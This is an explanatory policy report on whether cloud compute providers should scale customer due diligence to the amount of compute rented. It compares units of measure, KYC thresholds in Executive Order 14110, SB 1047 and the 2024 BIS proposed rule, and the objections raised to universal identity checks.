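# Tiering cloud customer due diligence by compute volume

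## Cloud compute, customer checks and the units for counting use

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over the internet. The most important component for artificial intelligence (AI) is the accelerator, a chip for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers use accelerators to train models, in long continuous computations called training runs, and to run the finished models, which is called inference. The largest models need tens of thousands of accelerators at once. Few developers can build data centres on that scale, so many rent from a compute provider, either a general cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, or a specialist such as CoreWeave. The US regulatory term for this service is infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

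Customer due diligence is how a business finds out who its customers are and what they want the service for. Banks have done it for decades. Several proposals would extend it to compute providers and base the depth of the checks on the amount of compute a customer rents, with light checks at signup and closer ones above a set level, the tier boundary. The effect of these proposals depends largely on how "amount" is defined and what providers already know about their customers.

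### How customers rent accelerators

The simplest way to rent cloud compute is on demand, where the customer starts a machine, pays by the second or the hour, and switches it off when done. Cloud companies limit how much each customer can rent this way. AWS gives each account a quota in each region, measured in virtual processors (vCPUs). AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default quota of zero for several types of accelerator machine, so a new customer has to request more. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* advises customers to base the request on their need, possible spikes in traffic, and the spare capacity they want in case machines fail.

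A reservation fixes the machines and the dates in advance. AWS sells short reservations, called Capacity Blocks, to customers who need accelerators for days or weeks. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, customers can reserve a block up to eight weeks before it starts. A block can contain at most 64 machines, and an organization can have at most 256 on any one date across all its accounts. With eight H100s per machine, those limits equal 512 accelerators per block and 2,048 per organization on any one date. Some blocks can start within 30 minutes, and machines in a block do not count against the on-demand quota.

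Bigger customers sign contracts for dedicated clusters. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes the usual contract as a multi-year, take-or-pay commitment to a stated amount of capacity, meaning the customer pays whether or not it uses the machines. At the end of 2025, these contracts ran for about five years on average. CoreWeave also offers pay-as-you-go access, so a single provider may supply the same kind of chip to a laboratory with a five-year commitment and to an unfamiliar customer paying by credit card.

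Resale puts a third company between the cloud provider and the customer. In its guide to buying through distributors, AWS (2024) describes two set-ups. In one, the customer keeps an AWS account under its own company name and email domain, but the billing and tax details are the distributor's. In the other, the distributor gives the customer access to an account the distributor owns, along with information about opening and using it. AWS then has a direct relationship with the distributor, and its account records may contain little about the company that uses the chips.

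### What a provider learns at signup

Opening a cloud account requires little information. AWS asks for an email address, contact details, a payment method, a billing address and a phone number that can receive a code. It also asks whether the account is personal or for a business. Activation typically takes minutes. Apart from some extra verification for accounts based in India, none of these steps establishes who owns the business.

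Providers gather more information about customers over time. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They found that providers typically collect names, tax identifiers, bank and card details, IP addresses, device types and sometimes government identity documents. Customers can falsify much of this. The billing record, which shows what hardware they ordered and for how many hours, is much harder for them to falsify because the provider generates it. Compute volume is therefore an appealing test, since the provider already has the figure and does not have to take the customer's word for it.

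### Due diligence in banks, and the cloud version

Banks check customers at three levels. Simplified due diligence is for customers who pose little risk, such as a public body or the holder of an account with a low cap on payments. The bank still identifies the customer but may ask for fewer documents and review them less often. Standard due diligence is for ordinary customers. The bank verifies the customer's identity, establishes who owns a corporate customer, asks what the account is for and monitors the transactions. Enhanced due diligence is for higher-risk customers, such as senior foreign politicians. The bank also asks where the money came from, gets a senior manager to approve the relationship and monitors it more closely. Heim and colleagues note that the bank may even commission an intelligence report on the customer or its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls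 the customer.

A bank moves a customer from one level to the next based on its assessment of the customer's risk. That assessment depends largely on the customer's country. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the standards, publishes a list of high-risk countries and calls on its members to apply enhanced checks to customers from them. Amounts matter too, but seldom alone. The best-known threshold in US banking law requires a bank to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 a day to the government, but crossing it does not by itself move the customer up a level.

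In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government set a threshold in total computation and require providers to run identity checks and enhanced due diligence on any project about to cross it. They suggested starting at the level of the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, which only a handful of developers had reached, and having the government revise the threshold regularly. Providers would track each customer's running total so that they could begin the checks in time. Above the threshold, they would identify the customer's owners and directors, ask for a broad account of the project's purpose, and continue monitoring use.

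The levels do not match those in banking exactly. A bank checks the ownership and purpose of an ordinary company account as part of its standard due diligence. Egan and Heim leave both checks until the customer nears the threshold, so standard due diligence in the cloud consists of basic identity checks. A signup with an email address, a card and a phone code is closer to a bank's simplified level, and may not reach even that. A customer just under the tier boundary would therefore face much less scrutiny than a corner shop opening a business account.

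### Capacity, time and work

"Compute volume" can mean any of three quantities, and writers on the subject slide between them.

Capacity is how much hardware a customer has at a given moment. The crudest measure is the number of chips, which doesn't account for their speed. US export controls therefore use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. TPP measures a chip's peak performance, so it is the same whether or not the chip is in use.

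The provider bills for time rented, measured in accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator rented for one hour, so ten accelerators for a day and 240 accelerators for an hour both come to 240 accelerator-hours.

Work done is the number of calculations the chips carried out. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The abbreviation causes trouble because FLOP per second, often written FLOP/s or FLOPS, measures speed and so belongs with capacity. Getting from speed to work also takes a figure for utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the share is always well short of one in a large training run. Put together:

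work in FLOP = accelerators × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

A rule that fixes one term on the right-hand side leaves the customer free to vary the others. For example, a customer running one machine with eight H100s uses about 70,000 accelerator-hours in a year. A customer running 2,048 H100s, the most an organization can hold in AWS Capacity Blocks, uses the same number in about 34 hours. At equal utilization, both do the same amount of computation, but the second customer has 256 times as many chips, so a limit on chips would treat the two very differently.

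Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds for both computing capacity and total computation. As Heim and colleagues describe it, companies had to report any computing cluster with fast internal networking that was capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, and any training run above 10^26 operations. The capacity threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. A cluster of 33,000 H100s falls well below it but can cross the training threshold in about three months. A company with 110,000 H100s that only ran inference would have had to report the cluster but would have had no training run to report.

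Accelerator-hours are a closer measure of the computation done, but not an exact one. At the same utilization, Nvidia's older A100 performs about a third as many calculations per hour as an H100. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer also pays for hours when the chips are idle. Even a carefully counted total of a customer's use could represent one large training run, a dozen small ones or a year of answering users' questions, so Heim and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on any single job.

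Hours and FLOP also accumulate over time, unlike capacity, so a limit on either needs an aggregation window, the period over which the provider adds up use before comparing it with the tier boundary. Without one, 160 H100s (20 machines) running steadily on any workload would pass 10^25 FLOP during a five-year contract, a level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

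### From FLOP to hours to dollars

Laws and proposals tend to set their thresholds in FLOP, but providers bill in hours, so one unit has to be converted to the other. Assuming 40% utilization, an H100 performs 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14, or about 3.96 × 10^14, FLOP per second. Over the 3,600 seconds in an hour, that is about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per accelerator-hour. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million accelerator-hours.

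The hourly price of an H100 varies a good deal. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $2.95 in the week to 28 November 2026. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which was due for revision in October 2026, listed $5.19 in US regions and $4.72 elsewhere. The table uses the $2.95 and $5.19 prices.

| Work done | Accelerator-hours on H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Cost at the EconoTimes price of $2.95 | Cost at the AWS price of $5.19 |
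|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 70 million | about 32,500 | $207 million | $364 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 7 million | about 3,250 | $21 million | $36 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | about 70,000 | about 33 | $207,000 | $364,000 |

A small company could pay for the compute in the bottom row out of a seed round and finish the work in three months on five machines. AWS's short reservations can't supply the top row, since even the maximum of 2,048 H100s would have to run continuously for almost four years. A customer aiming for 10^26 FLOP on chips of this kind therefore needs a dedicated cluster, which means negotiating a contract with a provider that knows roughly how much compute it is selling.

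The number of accelerator-hours needed for 10^26 FLOP depends on the assumed utilization. At 30% it is 94 million, and at 50% it is 56 million. Published conversions differ because of such assumptions, and sometimes for no clear reason. Heim and colleagues equate 10^26 operations with about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. At the 16-bit peak speed used here, that fleet would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would reach 10^26 in the same time at the same utilization. Many developers also train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the H100's peak speed is about twice as high, and a count of operations does not adjust for the lower precision.

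Dollars are a worse unit, though they look easier because they are on every provider's invoices. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of H100 transactions at specialist AI clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Prices also do not reliably fall as chips age. A worked example on the AWS price page lists eight H100s in Ohio at $31.46 an hour in March 2025, and the later list has them at $41.53, nearly a third more. If the tier boundary were set in dollars, a customer doing the same work could move up a tier because prices had risen.

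### Four views

Views on tiering by volume fall into roughly four groups. Some people, including Egan and Heim, would have providers make closer checks only above a high level of compute, where the most capable models are produced, and leave smaller customers largely alone. Others want providers to identify every customer, however little it uses, because they otherwise cannot tell which small accounts belong to the same customer. A third group would look first at the customer's country and its owners, up to the ultimate parent, and treat volume as secondary. The last group doubts that volume is a sound test, since small workloads can be dangerous and very large ones harmless, and the amount of compute needed for a given capability keeps changing.

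## The case for closer checks only above a high compute level

People who would reserve close checks for the largest customers argue that few organizations can afford to train a leading model, and that those that can could also afford to prove who owns them. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4. Capability also tends to rise with compute, so new and poorly understood abilities should appear first in the largest training runs. A high tier boundary would apply the checks to those runs and spare students, start-ups and ordinary companies.

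Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that cloud rental suits export control better than chip sales do. A government cannot recall a chip once it has left the country, but a provider can see how much compute each customer uses and switch it off. They wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, on their own behalf and not for the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim worked. They wanted providers to refuse above-threshold compute to organizations on the Entity List, the US list of foreign bodies subject to special export restrictions, but opposed a wider ban on customers in China. They argued that a few rented chips add little to what China already has, and that a ban would send business to providers elsewhere and speed up China's own chip industry. If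 a serious danger emerged, in their view, the government could tighten the rule and providers could cut customers off at once.

Part of that argument is now weaker. Heim and Egan thought it safe to wait because US developers would reach each new level of capability first, and Executive Order 14110 required them to give the government their safety-test results. The order has since been revoked, so the government can no longer rely on it for early warning.

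### How the scheme would run

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider uses billing records to estimate each customer's total operations. A contract for a huge cluster shows in advance that the customer will cross the compute threshold, so the provider can finish the checks before the work starts. For customers who buy compute gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reaches the threshold before the provider has completed the checks, the provider ends the customer's access.

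The faster a customer computes, the less time the provider has between the last warning and the cut-off. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and 40% utilization, a customer running 32,500 H100s reaches 50% of the threshold on day 45, 80% on day 72 and the threshold itself on day 90, so the provider has 18 days after the last warning. A customer running 100,000 H100s reaches the threshold in 29 days, which leaves the provider about six. Tracing the owners of a foreign company in six days would be hard, so for the fastest customers the contract matters far more than the warnings.

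After identifying a customer, the provider would compare it with the government's high-risk profile. Egan and Heim's suggested signs include being on the Entity List or a sanctions list, close ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more compute than the leading models need. The provider would report any match to the government, keep records of the large requests it grants and refuses, and watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that breaks the rules.

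Egan and Heim also want heavy penalties, based on what happened in banking. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

Customers below the threshold would still get some scrutiny. Egan and Heim proposed that the Commerce Department have providers report every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted for. A jump in small rentals from China, for example, could mean that developers there were splitting up large projects to avoid detection. Providers would also share information about customers nearing the threshold, using cryptography that reveals only the customers they have in common. Egan and Heim were also open to light identity checks for all cloud customers, with full checks only for those above the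 threshold.

### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

Two American texts came close to putting this idea into law. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set separate duties for training runs and clusters above its thresholds. Developers who trained a model above the 10^26 threshold had to tell the government how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone with a cluster above the capacity threshold had to report its location and total computing power if the machines were in one data centre and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

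The duty on cloud companies was narrower. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose regulations under which US providers would report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would name the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers would have to pass the same information to the US provider. Until the department wrote its own definition, a model counted only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second.

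Requiring both 10^26 operations and a minimum cluster capacity left a gap. A cluster of 33,000 H100s can pass 10^26 operations in about three months but is too small to meet the capacity condition, so a foreign customer training on one would not have triggered a report. The lower biological threshold didn't apply to the cloud clause, so a foreign customer could also have trained a large biology model on rented chips without triggering a report.

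The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, credits the order with showing that reporting by cloud providers is feasible, though untested against customers who try to evade it. That seems to give the order too much credit, since its cloud clause only instructed a department to propose regulations.

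California's version gave more detail on what a provider would do. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, was mainly about developers, but one clause covered operators of computing clusters of the size in the federal order. Their duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

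For such a customer, the operator needed written procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, email address and phone number
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- log the IP addresses used for access or administration, with dates and times
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
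- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

If the customer repeatedly used that much compute, the operator had to validate the original information and repeat the assessment before each use. The clause did not expressly require validation the first time. It also did not require the operator to find out who owned the customer, which is central to Egan and Heim's scheme, and it allowed a company to give corporate contact details instead of a named person's. The required checks were close to standard due diligence, but they applied only to customers using that much compute.

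The clause also set no period over which to add up a customer's compute. About 1,600 H100s at 40% utilization perform 10^26 operations in five years, so the clause, read literally, could cover a mid-sized customer on an ordinary long-term contract if the operator's cluster was big enough. The penalties were small compared with the business at stake. An operator faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations, while the H100-hours for a single 10^26-operation run cost about $207 million at $2.95 an hour.

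Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no operator ever had to write these procedures.

### Ways to set the boundary

Both texts relied on a fixed number of operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) give the reasons for using such a threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Training compute is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally produce a weaker model, which is less of a concern. Heim and Koessler wrote about rules for developers, but most of these reasons also apply to rules for customers.

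A provider sees a customer's total compute use, including experiments and failed attempts, so the same threshold is stricter for a cloud customer than for a developer judged only on training compute. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times the compute of the training itself. A customer could therefore use 10^26 operations while producing a model that took only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 to train.

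A fixed threshold that at first covered only a handful of companies would also gradually cover many more. Heim and Koessler put growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. If the largest run in one year just passes 10^26, the largest run two years later will be about 16 times bigger at that pace, and developers whose runs use a sixteenth as much compute as the leader's will also pass the threshold.

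The boundary could instead move with the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would keep the group of customers above it small. But setting it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) put the frontier at 10^25 FLOP. In July, Baker, Kulp and colleagues wrote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that frontier development was already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips. A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the March figure. A moving boundary also creates a safety problem, because it exempts customers whose models are just as capable as those that needed checking a year earlier.

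A limit on capacity is easier to administer than one on total compute, because the provider knows when it signs the contract how many chips the customer will get. But a capacity limit misses customers who run fewer chips for longer, and it catches large companies that only run inference. Baker and colleagues account for time by defining large-scale use as the amount of computing that thousands of top-end chips could do in several months. They chose this definition to track development near the frontier, and they don't tie it to a particular chip, so the amount rises as chips improve. They also say that a practical regime might start much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips. "Thousands" is precise enough for their subject, which is how states could check one another's compliance with an agreement, but a sales team would need a specific number to decide whether to check a customer.

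A customer's spending reflects its ability to pay for the checks, but it also changes with rental prices. SB 1047 added a spending condition to its compute threshold, and that condition would have mattered more as compute got cheaper. The $207 million run above exceeds the $100 million minimum, but training in 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed and the same utilization would cut the cost to about $104 million. If prices then fell slightly further, the dollar condition, rather than the 10^26 figure, would decide who was covered.

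There is little agreement on the level among proposals for international agreements on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that only four give a compute threshold. Three of those four set a level of total training compute at which licensing or monitoring would start, one at 10^22 FLOP and two at 10^25. The same three also set capacity thresholds, ranging from 16 H100s to 10^18 FLOP per second. The table converts the main figures into H100s, assuming 40% utilization for the training totals and peak 16-bit performance for capacity.

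| Boundary | Where it appears | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Lowest monitoring level in *How to Catch a GPU* | 3 H100s for 90 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Executive Order 14110, biological models | 33 H100s for 90 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Two other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* | 3,250 H100s for 90 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Executive Order 14110; SB 1047, with the cost condition | 32,500 H100s for 90 days |
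| 10^18 FLOP per second | Highest monitoring level for capacity in *How to Catch a GPU* | 1,000 H100s at once |
| 10^20 FLOP per second | Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047, clusters | 101,000 H100s at once |

Two months after proposing a threshold at the level of GPT-4, Egan and Heim backed the order's higher threshold of 10^26, partly because it excluded every existing model and would cover the next generation.

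### Who would change it, and how often

Almost everyone who proposes a threshold expects it to change. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews but set no interval for them. Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions "as needed on a regular basis", in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. SB 1047 required a state agency to issue new compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds stayed in force until it acted. In the European Union, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out, the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by delegated act, without sending the whole law back through Parliament.

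With compute growing fourfold a year, a boundary set at the level of the largest run would be a factor of four behind by the time of an annual review. Reviewing it every six months would reduce the gap to a factor of two. The drawback of frequent changes is that a customer could move in or out of the closer checks several times during a five-year contract.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder to settle than when to change it. Heim and Koessler give reasons for each direction. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. A reason to raise it would be that models at that level turn out to be fairly harmless, or that society gets better at coping with them. Cheaper compute also brings smaller companies above the threshold, and the checks are a greater burden for them. A regulator therefore can't just apply a formula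 and must judge how dangerous models of a given size are, even though the compute threshold was meant to avoid the need for that judgment.

### Whether the largest users are the most dangerous

The case for a high boundary depends on most of the danger coming from customers above it. There is decent evidence for part of this. Heim and Koessler point to scaling laws, the measured relationship between training compute and how well a model predicts its data. Better prediction tends to bring broader abilities, including dangerous ones. Anyone who wants to spot abilities that no model has yet shown should therefore look early at the largest training runs.

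Smaller customers may still pose risks, and supporters of a high threshold accept this. Egan and Heim acknowledge that less advanced models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons and cyberattacks. They would leave those risks to other safeguards, such as intelligence work and cooperation between government and industry, because monitoring every AI project would burden companies and produce more information than officials could use. Baker and colleagues accept that someone might do serious harm with a frontier model without running it at scale. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned more forcefully that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

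The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110 supports the objection. The order required reporting for some models at a thousandth of the general compute threshold, which would cost about $207,000 in H100 time at $2.95 an hour. A customer spending that much would be far below the 50% warning level in Egan and Heim's scheme.

Work done after the main training run further weakens the premise. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They say fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used in the original run, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Those percentages date from 2024, before developers began putting far more compute into reinforcement learning. Even so, a customer that starts from someone else's trained model can gain a lot of capability while staying well below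 the threshold.

The premise therefore holds best for new dangers, and only for a limited time. While only the largest training runs can produce a worrying ability, a high boundary covers everyone who can build it. As methods improve, smaller customers become able to build it too, and the boundary has to come down or other safeguards have to take over. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", and Heim and Koessler mostly agree. They would use compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, and then rely on tests of what those models can do.

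Closer checks may also add little for customers this large. Egan and Heim estimated that fewer than a dozen organizations trained on the scale of 10^26 operations, and that renting more than 512 accelerators usually meant negotiating with the provider. A provider supplying tens of thousands of chips to one customer will already have looked into whether that customer can pay. Egan and Heim respond that some companies do only what the law requires, and that the government learns nothing from providers' private inquiries. That is a good reason to require reports, but a weaker reason to expect the checks to uncover anyone, because a customer with something to hide would try to split its work to stay below the threshold. Egan and Heim saw this risk in banking, where people broke up cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting line, and they proposed making providers responsible for spotting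 a single customer behind several accounts.

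## The case for identifying every customer whatever they use

Supporters of universal identity checks first point to the customers a high compute boundary would miss. A hacker can steal data or spy on a network from an ordinary rented server with no accelerator, so no boundary set in FLOP would catch that customer. The fullest legal attempt to address this is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed US rule. Its preamble describes foreign hackers who use American cloud services for theft and espionage, then quickly move to new accounts, which makes them hard to trace.

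People using false identities also have good reason to start small. A free trial or a cheap server attracts little attention, and losing the account does them almost no harm. If the provider checks identity only once a customer is large, the customer may already have finished with the account or built up a payment history that makes it look respectable. It isn't clear how much harm early checks would prevent. BIS admitted that it could not say how many attacks relied on rented infrastructure, and that it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits.

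### Adding up use requires knowing the customer

There is also a case for identifying every customer even if the only concern is very large training runs. A tier boundary applies to a customer's total use, which the provider can calculate only if it knows which accounts belong to that customer. A provider that checks identity only after the total crosses the boundary therefore lacks the information it needs to know when to check.

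Suppose the boundary is 10^25 FLOP and one person owns twenty companies, each of which runs about 163 H100s for 90 days. At 40% utilization, the companies together reach the boundary. Each uses 5% of it and spends about $1 million at $2.95 an hour. The provider sees twenty medium-sized customers, none of them near the 50% warning level in Egan and Heim's scheme.

Providers can link some accounts without verifying anyone, because careless customers reuse payment cards, devices and IP addresses. A careful customer would use different ones for each account. Verifying company names would not help much either, since each of the twenty companies has its own name and the provider would have to learn that they share an owner. The argument therefore supports asking small corporate customers who owns them, which is a much more demanding check than sending a code to a phone.

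### Whom the 2024 proposal covered

The identity checks in the proposed rule came from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. President Biden reversed many of Trump's late orders but kept this one after several large cyberattacks, according to Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021). Executive Order 14110 later added duties concerning foreign resellers and large AI models, and BIS combined the requirements of both orders in one proposal, published on 29 January 2024.

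The proposal covered any US person or company offering IaaS, including US resellers, with no exception for small providers. Its definition of IaaS included free trials, small virtual servers, whole machines and proxy services, but not domain name registration. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers did not count as US providers.

A US provider would have had to make sure that its foreign resellers identified their customers to the same standard. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a failure, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship. This would have helped with accounts that foreign distributors own.

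### What providers would collect and verify

Each provider would write and follow a Customer Identification Program, a set of procedures for finding out who its customers were. It would first establish whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a term that covered citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone located in the country. If they all were, the rest of the rule, including the duty to verify identity, would not apply. The provider would still have to take reasonable care over anyone who claimed to be a US person, since a foreign hacker would probably make that claim.

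The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted foreign customers to provide their name, address, email address, phone number, means and source of payment, and where they would use the service. Companies would also have to give their country of incorporation and name their beneficial owners. The provider would log the IP addresses used to access or manage the account, with dates and times.

Before opening an account, the provider would verify the customer's identity through documents or other methods of its choice, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. The provider would have to set out in its procedures when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if verification failed. Once a year the provider would certify to the Commerce Department that its program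 was up to date.

A beneficial owner was any individual who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. Providers had to verify foreign owners the same way as foreign customers and require customers to report new owners. Five people with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so only the control test could make any of them a beneficial owner, and BIS was still asking the public what "substantial control" should mean. Because the definition covered only individuals, the American subsidiary of a foreign company with thousands of small shareholders might have no 25% owner. It could then pass as a US customer unless someone abroad counted as controlling it.

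Unlike California's SB 1047, the program did not require providers to ask what the customer wanted the computers for.

### The exemption for abuse-prevention programs

Providers could avoid the identity checks if they had an approved program for spotting and responding to signs of misuse, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which providers qualified after consulting the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Cooperating with law enforcement would count in a provider's favour, as would joining a consortium that shared data on abuse while protecting privacy. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, convened companies and consulted people with experience of banks' customer checks to work out how such programs might operate.

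The exemption suits stopping hacking, since an account's activity may reveal more than the name on it. It is less suited to adding up the compute used by a single owner, because an exempt provider could be very good at stopping attacks and still not know that twenty of its customers had the same owner.

### Where volume came in

Under the proposal, compute volume mattered only for a separate duty to report large training runs. A provider would have to tell the Commerce Department when it knew that a foreign person's transaction had resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that might help with malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions for such a model later and said they might include a compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 had already set interim conditions.

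The provider had 15 days to report, counted from the transaction or from when it learned of it. Foreign resellers had the same 15 days to report to the provider, which then had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report went well beyond the details taken at signup. It included:

- the ultimate beneficial owner
- the estimated number of operations in the training run, and its expected start and end dates
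- training practices, including the accelerators used
- how the customer protected the finished model from theft, and any serious security breaches in the past four years.

A foreign customer with one cheap server would have had to prove its identity, and if it trained a very large model, the provider would also have had to file a report. An American customer with only American owners would have faced neither requirement, however much compute it used. Providers exempt from the identity checks would still have had to file the training reports, which had to include names, addresses and owners. For those providers the design was close to a tiered scheme, because they would have had to identify a customer only when it carried out a large training run.

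Penalties were much heavier than in California's bill. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For a 10^26-operation run costing $207 million, the maximum could be $414 million.

### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

The rule appears never to have gone beyond a proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the Commerce Department's plans for trade rules in July 2026 and did not list the proposal as upcoming, delayed, completed or withdrawn. This is weak evidence that the department has dropped it, because a list of trade rules might leave out a cloud security rule anyway.

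The Commerce Department could probably still finish the half of the proposal that covers identity checks, but it would need a new basis for the training reports. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for those reports and for the duties concerning foreign resellers. Executive Order 13984, the basis for the identity checks, seems to have survived. Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2025 amended two other orders, according to Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations' Requirements* (2025).

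The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. The rule is separate from the 2024 plan to verify foreign customers of every size and does not revive it.

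### Objections and replies

Most of the objections came from cloud companies' trade groups, but civil liberties organizations also objected. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that providers would build up large stores of personal data, which governments could demand and hackers could steal. BIS had tried to limit these risks by restricting access to staff who needed the records and calling for protections such as encryption. But it told providers to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used, and set no maximum. The worry about stolen data seems justified, particularly for small hosting companies with little money for security.

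The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) made the narrower legal complaint that the training reports ignored the Stored Communications Act, a US law that protects the customer records of many cloud companies from disclosure. That objection concerns what providers must send to the government, so it would apply equally to a tiered scheme that required reports only on large customers.

For small customers, the check itself is the problem. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) objected to imposing these procedures on all IaaS providers and warned of a threat to online speech and commerce. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such checks costly, especially for small businesses, and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale". BIS estimated that the work takes about 20 minutes of staff time per customer,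 which is much harder to justify for a free trial than for a cluster contract.

BIS addressed some of these concerns in the rule's design. Providers could fit their procedures to their size and risks, and resellers could adopt their supplier's program instead of writing their own. BIS refused to exempt small providers because attackers could then use them. These responses mainly address the burden on small providers. A student in Kenya who wanted to rent a server for a weekend would still have had to prove their identity.

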